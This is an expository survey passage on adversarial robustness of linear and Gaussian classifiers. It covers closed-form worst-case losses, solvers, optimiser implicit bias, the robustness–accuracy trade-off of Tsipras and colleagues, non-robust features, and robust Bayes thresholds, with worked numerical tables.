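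Setting ε to a default that shrinks as the training set grows is a way to control overfitting. Someone who expects attacks of a certain size cannot choose ε this way, because more training data does not weaken the attacker.

### Faster solvers

For a linear model under l∞, PGD does no better than FGSM, and training on FGSM examples amounts to gradient descent on the closed-form loss. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this training is still slow, because ‖w‖₁ is not differentiable wherever a weight is zero. After k steps, the loss is guaranteed only to be within O(1/√k) of its minimum.

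Their solver for classification moves the kink out of the loss by adding a variable t, which stands for the margin the attacker removes. Up to a scaling of t, the problem becomes

minimise the average of ℓ(y w·x − t), subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖*

At the solution t equals ε‖w‖*, since a larger t would only raise the loss. The new loss is smooth in w and t. Each step follows its gradient and then projects w and t back to the nearest pair that satisfies the constraint, which for an l∞ attacker mainly requires sorting the weights. The guaranteed distance now shrinks like 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. Making it 100 times smaller thus takes about 100 times as many steps, or 10 times with momentum, compared with 10,000 times for FGSM training. (This projected gradient descent acts on the weights, while the attack of the same name acts on the input.)

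For regression, the solver uses the fact that (p + q)² is the minimum of p²/η + q²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1. This replaces the square of a sum with a sum of squares, which ridge regression can handle. The solver alternates between solving a weighted ridge regression and updating the weights on examples and features. Examples with small errors get more weight in the next round. On the full wheat data, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

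### Extending the formula to kernels

A kernel method first maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x), which may have infinitely many entries, and then applies a linear model to it. The prediction can be a very nonlinear function of x, so there is generally no formula for the worst change to the input. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change φ(x) directly instead. The model is linear in φ(x), so the familiar formula returns:

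worst-case squared loss = (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

Here f is the prediction function and ‖f‖ is its norm in the kernel's feature space. If every permitted change to x moves φ(x) by at most ε, this is an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause. With a linear kernel, the bound is exact and is the l2 case. With other kernels it may be loose, because many vectors near φ(x) do not correspond to any input.

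The 2025 algorithm repeatedly solves a weighted kernel ridge regression, much like the linear solver. Setting the budget again doesn't require knowing the noise level. On clean data, the default budget often did about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

### What the training algorithm favours

When many linear classifiers fit the training data perfectly, the optimisation algorithm affects which one training finds, and so how robust it is. Faghri and colleagues combine the link between robustness and the dual norm with a known result about optimisers. Suppose a hyperplane separates the classes, and training minimises an ordinary loss such as e^−margin without any attack. Gradient descent then converges in direction to the classifier that withstands the largest l2 budget on the training set. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient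 at each step, does the same for l∞ attacks. Sign gradient descent, which changes all weights by equal amounts, does the same for l1 attacks.

A training set of two inputs is enough to see the difference. Let (2, 1) have label +1 and (−2, −1) have label −1, and start each method from zero weights. Gradient descent moves along (2, 1), coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign gradient descent raises both weights equally. Scaled so that both margins are 1, the classifiers have these weights and flipping distances:

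| Method | Weights | l∞ attacker | l2 attacker | l1 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Sign gradient descent | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

Each method is best against one type of attack. Ordinary gradient descent provides some robustness without adversarial training, but not the kind needed against l∞ attacks, which researchers test most often. The model's architecture also affects which attacks the classifier resists best. A network of convolution layers without nonlinear units still computes a linear function, but gradient descent on its layers favours weights that use few frequencies.

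Adversarial training does not remove these preferences. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that both the optimiser and the architecture can significantly affect how robust a linear model is after adversarial training. This is easiest to understand for small perturbation budgets, where many directions of w can bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

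Adversarial training does not always find the most robust classifier, even when ε is the largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand. At that ε, the most robust classifier has a worst-case margin of zero on the inputs nearest its decision boundary, and scaling up the weights does not change this. Faghri and colleagues note that another classifier can have a lower average loss by getting one training input wrong and classifying the rest with high confidence.

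### When attacker and learner take turns

Adversarial training is often described as a game in which the attacker perturbs the data, the learner fits a model to the perturbed data, and the two repeat this until nothing changes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear SVM with a penalty on the squared length of w. In the paper's model, the features are independent given the label y, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. A feature is called non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

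Suppose a feature has μ = 0.01 and a positive weight, and ε = 0.02. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class +1 and raises it by 0.02 in class −1. Its perturbed mean is now −0.01y, so the learner gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the feature in the opposite direction, which makes the mean 0.03y, and the learner returns to a positive weight. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge.

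The game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean, so that the feature's average no longer depends on the label, and the learner gives the feature zero weight. Every equilibrium has the same classifier. Once the weight is zero, the attacker loses nothing by using less than the full budget on that feature, but a full-budget attack would make the feature informative again and give the learner a reason to use it.

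Minimising the closed-form loss avoids the cycle and gives every non-robust feature zero weight, because this loss includes the attacker's response to any change in the weights. The learner in the game treats the perturbations as fixed.

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with training on the closed-form loss, using simulated data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a model with 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while training on the closed-form loss gave 70% for both. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with ε = 64/255, taking five gradient steps in each round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with the closed-form loss and 20% with alternating training.

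With one gradient step between attacks, the two methods had similar robust accuracy on the digits. With two, alternating training lost about 10 points, and with three almost 20. One step is safe because, on a freshly perturbed input, the gradient with respect to w equals the gradient of the closed-form loss, wherever that gradient exists. It becomes out of date only when the learner continues without a new attack. Standard adversarial training of networks usually attacks each batch afresh, so the proof describes a more extreme procedure. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also cautions that game analyses of this kind rely on toy models, but describes a similar mechanism in deep networks, which can memorise non-robust features late in training, after the learning rate has been lowered.

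### Stochastic gradient descent under attack

Even with the closed-form loss, adversarial training can behave differently from ordinary regression. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses each example once, with many features and an l2 attacker. For ordinary least squares without noise in the outputs, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best ones, but no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version on Gaussian data. In the ordinary problem, every example's gradient is zero at the true weights, so the steps shrink on their own. Under attack, individual examples still have errors and nonzero gradients at the best weights, so SGD with a constant rate keeps moving the weights.

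Sabelli proves that the loss evolves, up to constant factors that do not depend on the number of features, as it would under SGD on ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. The expanded squared loss shows where both come from. On Gaussian data with mean zero, the average size of the errors is about 0.8 times their root mean square, S. Substituting this into the middle term and differentiating gives the average gradient:

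(1 + 0.8ε‖w‖₂/S) × ordinary gradient + 2(ε² + 0.8εS/‖w‖₂) w

The first factor acts like a higher learning rate, and the second term pulls the weights towards zero as a ridge penalty does. Both depend on the ratio ‖w‖₂/S, which changes during training. As the errors shrink relative to the weights, the effective learning rate rises and the pull towards zero weakens. If the ratio converges, the final weights are those of an ordinary ridge regression whose penalty is the limit of the adaptive one.

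A learning rate that changes at every step can restore steady progress. The Polyak step size sets the rate to bring the weights closer to the minimiser, but computing it requires information about the minimiser that is unavailable in practice. Exact line search instead picks the rate that lowers the adversarial loss most at the next step. It can approach the minimiser more slowly, especially when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

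## Features that predict well but can be reversed

On Balcan and colleagues' simulated data, linear classifiers had either 100% standard and 0% robust accuracy, or 70% of both. No training method could have combined 100% standard accuracy with 70% robust accuracy. In *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove that on data of this kind every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool, however much data it learns from. They wanted to explain why adversarial training steadily lowered the standard accuracy of neural networks as ε grew. Many researchers thought of adversarial training as an especially powerful form of data augmentation, which ought to raise accuracy.

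### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03.

The weak features are then the same as the 10,000 Gaussian features in the earlier example, whose means were each shifted only 0.03 standard deviations toward the label. One of them alone predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their average is correct with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%.

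An l∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves their means from ηy to −ηy, the means for the other class, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard and 95% robust accuracy.

The Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible standard accuracy, uses all the features:

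| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 0.53% |

Any classifier that comes close to the Bayes classifier must rely on the weak features, regardless of its training sample. The attacker can therefore compute the perturbation without seeing the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

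### Why no classifier can have both

The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. For p of at least one half and an l∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error

In the proof, the attacker subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature and leaves the strong one unchanged. Attacked inputs with label +1 whose strong feature is +1 then have the same distribution as unaltered inputs with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so any classifier predicts +1 equally often on both groups. That prediction is correct for the first group but wrong for the second. The first group makes up p/2 of all attacked inputs, and the second makes up (1 − p)/2 of all unaltered inputs. The first group's contribution to accuracy under attack is therefore p/(1 − p) times the second group's contribution to standard error.

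If the strong feature is −1, the two shares swap and the factor is (1 − p)/p, which is no larger. The same holds for label −1 by symmetry. Adding the four cases shows that accuracy under this attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under one permitted attack, which completes the proof.

The argument does not depend on training data, so it applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. For p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound is 95%, which is tight because a classifier that uses only the strong feature attains it. It also follows that no classifier has robust accuracy above p.

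Between these extremes, a classifier can come close to the bound by randomly choosing which features to use for each input. If it uses the strong feature for 20% of inputs and the average of the weak ones for the rest, and the attacker cannot predict the choice, it has 98.9% standard accuracy and 19.1% robust accuracy. At that standard accuracy, the bound limits robust accuracy to 21%.

In Fawzi and colleagues' images of vertical and horizontal lines, the line's direction always indicated the correct class, so a nonlinear classifier could resist the attack by relying on direction. In this model, the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and only the weak features can correct those errors.

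### What a support vector machine learns

A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues describes the classifier that training produces. They minimise the average hinge loss of a soft-margin SVM over the whole distribution, with the weight vector fixed at length 1 and η at least 4/√d. The resulting SVM has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at ε = 2η. If training minimises the worst-case loss instead, both accuracies equal p for any ε from 2η up to 1.

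In ordinary training, symmetry gives all the weak features the same weight. The score is then w₁x₁ + vz, where z is the sum of the weak features divided by √d. With η = 4/√d, yz has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. If v were below 1/√2, the inputs whose strong feature is wrong would alone contribute more than 0.016(1 − p) to the hinge loss. Using only z gives a hinge loss below 0.0004, which is lower whenever p ≤ 0.975. For such p, the best v is therefore at least 1/√2, and w₁ is no larger than v. Since yz exceeds 1 for more than 99% of inputs, z determines nearly every prediction. The attack changes the mean of yz to −4, which makes nearly every prediction wrong.

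Under adversarial training, a weak feature with positive weight wᵢ adds wᵢ(yxᵢ − ε) to the worst-case margin. This term averages wᵢ(η − ε), which is negative when ε exceeds η. The feature then lowers the margin on average and adds noise, so setting its weight to zero reduces both the loss and the penalty on the weights.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found the same selection in a toy model trained on artificial data that included 70 non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 at every sparsity level tested, including levels where ordinary training kept every feature.

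### Telling 5s from 7s

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST, using 784 pixel weights, the cross-entropy loss and 100 passes of gradient descent. For the adversarially trained classifier, they used l∞ perturbations with ε = 0.2.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered training digits | 98.38% | 94.05% |
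| Accuracy on attacked training digits | 13.69% | 76.05% |
| Accuracy on attacked test digits | 14.95% | 74.65% |
| l1 norm of w | 41.08 | 13.69 |

The fall from 98.38% to 94.05% agrees with the theory, but the figures for unaltered test digits are unusable. One version of the paper gives 70.05% for ordinary and 92.10% for adversarial training, which would mean adversarial training raised accuracy. A later version swaps the two numbers, but then the adversarially trained classifier does better on attacked digits than on unaltered ones, which is impossible because the worst-case attack only lowers a linear classifier's margins. The table also gives 13.69 as both a percentage and a norm, so one may be a copying error.

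For a weight of the right sign, pixel i contributes |wᵢ|(|E[yxᵢ]| − ε) to the average worst-case margin, where E[yxᵢ] is the pixel's average after multiplication by the label. A pixel should therefore help only if |E[yxᵢ]| is above ε, though this rule is rough because it ignores noise and the relations between pixels. Consistent with the rule, the adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold. The ordinarily trained classifier also used very weakly correlated pixels, including some in the background. Some of these correlations may be due to chance in a finite sample, just as N tosses of a fair coin usually give an imbalance of about √N between heads and tails.

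Tsipras and colleagues also trained classifiers in the ordinary way on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. Adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. With only a few strong pixels, the classifier was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is somewhat surprising, because adversarial training of a linear classifier is a convex problem. However, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss doesn't necessarily have the highest robust accuracy, and 100 passes through the training data may not have been enough to reach the minimum.

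### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extend the idea beyond single pixels by defining a feature as any function f of the input x, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature's usefulness is the average of y f(x), where y is the label. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has lowered y f(x) as far as the budget allows on each input. A robust feature has positive robust usefulness, while a useful non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered inputs but has negative robust usefulness.

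For a linear feature a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives the formula

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖*/s

In the example with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.06, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 and a robust usefulness of 0.84. The sum of the weak features is more useful, at 0.95, but its robust usefulness is −0.95.

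Goh also applied the formula to photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the data's main directions of variation as features. None of these directions was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained ones were less robust but also less useful. Adding up many of them, with each sign chosen to match the label, did produce a useful non-robust feature, as the model predicts.

But the definition also includes features that have little to do with this pooling. Suppose we add the strong feature to the sum of 10,000 pure-noise features, scaled so that the sum has a standard deviation of 1. The result has a usefulness of 0.64 and a robust usefulness of about −3.6, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though its only useful part is robust. Goh regards finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

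An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that real images contain non-robust features of the first kind. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network took it for the next class in the list, then changed its label to that class, so every image looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class of unaltered images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that mixtures of strong features and noise could not produce this result, because the attack would reverse only the noise and the new network would learn to connect the strong feature with the wrong label.

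They also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, as Nakkiran (2019) showed by constructing some that exploit no such pattern. Later work casts doubt on how general the useful patterns are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images built from a 200-class dataset to contain only non-robust features. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy was 65% of that from training on natural images. With contrastive learning, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture, the figure was 7%.

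Ilyas and colleagues also built training images meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and reported a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It also reported that the images still contained non-robust features. Removing non-robust features from real data is evidently much harder than setting a few thousand weights to zero.

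### What the theorem depends on

The trade-off requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. If the strong feature is always right (p = 1), it alone gives 100% standard and robust accuracy. For p below 1, switching from the Bayes classifier to the strong feature lowers standard accuracy by at most 1 − p, which is 0.1 percentage points when the strong feature is right 99.9% of the time. Even when a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, ordinary training can find one that is accurate but not robust, as it does on data that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

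The budget ε also has to be large compared with the weak features' means. At ε = η, the attacker can make the weak features useless by moving their means to zero, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed p. At ε = η/2, the weak features still carry information after the attack. In the example with p = 0.95, the linear score 0.98x₁ + z then gives 99.9% standard and 97.8% robust accuracy. Halving the budget again would narrow the gap between standard and robust accuracy further.

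The most debatable assumption is that the true label stays the same when the attacker reverses most of the evidence for it. For example, an attacked input might have label +1, a strong feature of about 1 and z = −3. Someone who knew the distribution of unaltered inputs, but not about the attack, would put the odds at about 3.5 million to one in favour of −1. Under the theorem, answering −1 counts as an error. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) object to this way of counting errors when the perturbation changes the true label.

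Tsipras and colleagues answer that the permitted perturbations reflect an assumption about human perception. People would not change their minds about an image after such a small change, so a classifier meant to agree with people should not either. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. The objection to using a weak feature is that people don't use it, even though it may be good evidence.

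Images from trained networks give this answer some support. Tsipras and colleagues altered pictures to raise the loss, allowing much larger changes than those used in training. The altered pictures often looked like real members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy versions of the original when it was trained in the standard way. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares the image regions that influence two networks' predictions on medical images of organs. The robust network's regions changed less under attack and made more anatomical sense.

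However, the answer fits the model less well when people supply the labels. If the strong feature stands for what people see, it should then almost always match the label, so p is close to 1 and the trade-off nearly disappears. A larger trade-off is more plausible when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy that shows whether a tumour on a scan was malignant. A radiologist's visual impression can then be wrong, and a classifier may correct it by using faint patterns that no radiologist notices.

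## Gaussian classes: when the most accurate boundary is not the most robust

Tsipras and colleagues built their trade-off from one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, but much simpler data can also produce one. Suppose the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. If both distributions are known, the Bayes classifier has an exact formula. In many cases the robust Bayes classifier, which has the lowest robust error, has one too. A trade-off exists when the two classifiers differ. They coincide in the simplest case, but unequal class sizes, unequal variances or an l∞ attacker can each make them differ.

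### Equal classes: a gap but no trade-off

In the simplest case, the classes are equally common, the features are independent within each class, and each feature has variance 1. The attacker has an l2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖, the l2 length of μ. The Bayes classifier predicts the sign of μ·x. Half the distance between the class means is ‖μ‖, so Shi and Ding's formulas, written as accuracies, become

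standard accuracy = Φ(‖μ‖)
robust accuracy = Φ(‖μ‖ − ε)

A single attack is enough to prove that no classifier has higher robust accuracy than the Bayes classifier. The attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction from its own class's mean to the other class's mean, regardless of the classifier. The shifted classes are still Gaussian with variance 1, but their means are now ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint. No classifier can tell them apart with accuracy above Φ(‖μ‖ − ε), even one designed for this attack. The Bayes classifier's robust accuracy equals this limit, so it is also the robust Bayes classifier.

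With ‖μ‖ = 2, this classifier's standard accuracy is 97.7%. Its robust accuracy is 93.3% at ε = 0.5 and 84.1% at ε = 1, so the gaps are 4.4 and 13.6 percentage points. Another classifier could have a smaller gap only by doing worse on unaltered inputs. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can give both classes the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

### When one class is rarer

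Now let class +1 make up a share π of the inputs, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is positive when class +1 is the minority. Only an input's position along the line through the two means matters. Call this position t = μ·x/‖μ‖, so that the classes are centred at ‖μ‖ and −‖μ‖. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for ε below ‖μ‖, the best rules predict +1 under these conditions:

Bayes classifier: t > q/(2‖μ‖)
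robust Bayes classifier: t > q/(2(‖μ‖ − ε))

The robust threshold is the ordinary Bayes threshold for two classes whose means are each ε closer to the midpoint. These closer classes overlap more, so an input's position is weaker evidence of its label, and the relative class sizes should have more influence on the threshold. The robust boundary therefore lies further towards the minority class than the most accurate boundary.

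For ‖μ‖ = 1, a minority share of 20% and ε = 0.5, q is ln 4, or about 1.386. The two thresholds are 0.693 and 1.386:

| Threshold on t | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway between the means) | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.693 (Bayes classifier) | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| 1.386 (robust Bayes classifier) | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| None (always predict −1) | 80% | 80% |

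Under attack, the Bayes classifier does slightly worse than a rule that always predicts the majority class. The robust Bayes classifier beats that rule by only 1.4 percentage points, and it beats the Bayes classifier only on the majority class, where its robust accuracy is 97.0% compared with 88.4%. On the minority class, its robust accuracy is 18.8%, compared with 42.3% for the Bayes classifier. If the minority class is the one that matters, such as malicious files among harmless ones, the classifier with the best overall robust accuracy may be the wrong choice.

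### Why no other classifier does better

The attack argument for equal classes also shows that the second threshold gives the lowest robust error. Dobriban and colleagues use a different proof that covers both standard and robust error.

A classifier fails on an input of class +1 if it assigns the label −1 to any point within ε of that input. Its robust error on class +1 is therefore the probability that an input from that class falls in the region labelled −1 after the region is expanded by ε in every direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane) gains the least probability from this expansion among all regions with the same Gaussian probability.

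For any classifier, we can replace the region it labels −1 with a half-space perpendicular to μ that has the same probability under class +1. The standard error on class +1 stays the same, and the robust error does not rise. We can then do the same for the region labelled +1, using its probability under class −1.

The two half-spaces leave no unlabelled strip between them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, a half-space of this kind has the highest probability under class −1 among all regions with the same probability under class +1. The probabilities of the two half-spaces under class −1 therefore add up to at least 1, so the half-spaces must touch or overlap. Trimming any overlap can only reduce errors, and it leaves a linear classifier at least as good as the original on both measures.

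It follows that even a deep network with unlimited training data could not avoid the trade-off, and that for any classifier, some threshold on t does at least as well on both accuracies. The thresholds from 0.693 to 1.386 form the Pareto frontier, where raising one accuracy means lowering the other. Each accuracy changes slowly near its peak, so a small move from either end of this range only slightly lowers the accuracy that peaks there. Raising the threshold from 0.693 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 0.6 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.7. Raising it further to 1.386 lowers standard accuracy by another 1.9 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.6.

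The trade-off nearly disappears when the classes are well separated. With ‖μ‖ = 3 and the same ε and class sizes, the most accurate threshold is 0.231 and the most robust is 0.277. Choosing the robust one lowers standard accuracy by only about 0.001 percentage points.

The gap also shrinks under a weaker definition of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the proof to classifiers that may fail under a small share ρ of the permitted perturbations, where ρ = 0 is the worst case. In high dimensions, most perturbations hardly change the score. With 784 features and ρ = 1%, a budget of 0.5 affects the threshold about as much as a worst-case budget of 0.04. The threshold in the example therefore rises only from 0.693 to about 0.72.

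### A third class makes the boundary jump

Dobriban and colleagues also place a third Gaussian class between the other two. The Bayes classifier then usually labels a band in the middle as the third class. If the band is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the classifier gets none of the middle class right under attack, while the band still takes space from the outer classes. A robust classifier should therefore give the middle class either a band wider than 2ε or no band.

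Suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, the outer classes are equally common, and ε = 0.4. If the middle class makes up 41% of inputs, the best robust rule of this kind ignores it and splits the line at 0. If it makes up 42%, the best rule assigns everything between −2.35 and 2.35 to the middle class, including about 91% of the inputs from the outer classes. The two rules have almost equal robust accuracy at these shares, so a small change in class sizes can change which one is better. Without an attacker, the change from 41% to 42% only moves the best boundaries from ±0.83 to ±0.87.

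A trade-off exists here even though the data are symmetric. When the middle class makes up 41% of the data, the Bayes classifier has 57.8% standard accuracy and 37.8% robust accuracy, while the rule that ignores the middle class has 49.6% and 42.8%. Dobriban and colleagues prove that their three-class rule is the best among classifiers that either ignore the middle class or keep the outer regions more than 2ε apart, and they conjecture that it is the best among all classifiers.

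### When some features vary less than others

Unequal variances can cause a much larger trade-off, even between equally common classes. Let both classes have the covariance matrix Σ, which for independent features simply lists their variances along its diagonal. For a linear classifier with weights w and no bias, the worst-case margin is Gaussian with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₂ and variance wᵀΣw. Its robust accuracy against an l2 attacker is therefore

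Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw))

At ε = 0, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ. For independent features, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. A feature with a small mean can therefore get a very large weight if its variance is even smaller, which lets an attacker shift the classifier's score a lot by changing that feature slightly.

To find the best weights at a positive ε, suppose the attacker subtracts a fixed vector z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The class means become μ − z and −(μ − z), and the best rule against this attack has weights

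w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

The most damaging shift against a classifier with weights w points along w and has length ε. So we look for a pair in which z = τw for some number τ ≥ 0. Substituting this and multiplying by Σ gives Σw = μ − τw, and hence

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖₂ = ε

where I is the identity matrix. Exactly one τ satisfies the second condition as long as ε is below ‖μ‖. For this pair, z is the worst attack on w, and w is the best response to z. The accuracy of w under its worst attack thus equals the highest accuracy that any classifier can have against z, which means that no classifier, linear or not, has higher robust accuracy.

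*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves the general result that a linear rule is optimal for equally common Gaussian classes and any norm. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates it in the simpler form with Σ⁻¹(μ − z). *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the version with τ and credits the earlier papers. It also proves that, with unlimited data, minimising the worst-case logistic loss of a linear classifier leads to this direction.

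Adding τ to every variance has the same effect as a ridge penalty. It sharply reduces the weights of features whose variance is far below τ and hardly changes the weights of those whose variance is well above it. As ε grows, so does τ, and the weights get closer to being proportional to the means.

In one example, two independent features have means μ = (1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01, and the l2 budget is 0.2. The first feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The second alone gives 97.7%, because its mean is a fifth as large but its standard deviation is a tenth as large. The Bayes weights are (1, 20). Solving for τ gives about 0.094, and the robust weights are proportional to (1, 2.11).

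| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), second feature only | 97.7% | 50% |
| (1, 20), Bayes classifier | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| (1, 5) | 96.3% | 81.0% |
| (1, 2.11), robust Bayes classifier | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| (1, 0), first feature only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The attacker's best shift against the robust Bayes classifier is about (0.086, 0.181). This reduces the feature means to 0.914 and 0.019, so the second feature is nearly useless under attack, but dropping it would still lower both accuracies. The weights (1, 5) are given by (Σ + 0.031I)⁻¹μ and lie between the two optimal rules. Compared with the robust Bayes classifier, they gain 4.5 points of standard accuracy and lose 1.5 points of robust accuracy, so they may well be the more sensible choice.

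### The condition for a trade-off

By Kumano's condition, independent features produce a trade-off exactly when ε is positive and at least two features with nonzero means have different variances. The robust weight of a feature with variance λ is its Bayes weight times λ/(λ + τ). If the features with nonzero means all have the same variance, this factor only rescales the weights, which does not change the classifier. If two of their variances differ, their weights shrink by different factors, so the weight vector changes direction. For correlated features, the same condition applies to the principal axes of Σ, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently. The Bayes classifier is essentially unique, so a nonlinear rule cannot avoid the trade-off either.

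Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the spread of the data. If the distance an attacker could move inputs in each direction were proportional to the data's standard deviation in that direction, the same classifier would be best at every budget. In the two-feature example, such an attacker with a budget of 0.2 could change the first feature by 0.2 or the second by 0.02, and the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy would be 97.9%. An ordinary l2 attacker with the same budget can change the second feature by 0.2, which is twice its standard deviation.

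Kumano's experiments show the same trade-off in trained models. The data had 100 features, ten of them with nonzero means and with variances from 0.01 to 10, and the attacker had an l2 budget of 0.8. The model was a linear transformer, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models. It reads labelled examples of a new problem and then classifies further inputs without changing its parameters. For each problem, its score is a linear function of the input, so Kumano could compute the worst attack exactly. The table sets the results with 1,000 labelled examples per problem beside the values that the formulas give:

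| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, calculated | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 98.4% | 45.1% |
| Robust Bayes classifier, calculated | 94.3% | 77.8% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 94.0% | 77.6% |

Adversarial training came within half a point of the robust Bayes classifier on both standard and robust accuracy. Ordinary training fell 0.9 points short of the best standard accuracy and had far higher robust accuracy than the Bayes classifier, though its robust accuracy varied by about 13 points between runs. On data like these, a small change to the most accurate rule can greatly change robust accuracy, so two models with similar standard accuracy may differ widely under attack.

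### An l∞ attacker removes the weak features

Against an l∞ attacker, equal variances no longer prevent a trade-off. Let the classes again be equally common, with independent features of variance 1. The attacker can now shift each feature's mean by up to ε without using up any budget for the others. Its best shift moves every mean ε closer to zero, or all the way to zero if the mean is smaller than ε. The best weights are the means that remain:

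wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) × max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

This operation, called soft-thresholding, drops every feature whose mean is no larger than ε and shrinks the influence of the rest. Bhagoji and colleagues show that no classifier of any kind does better. For unequal class sizes, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier uses the same weights and predicts +1 when w·x exceeds q/2.

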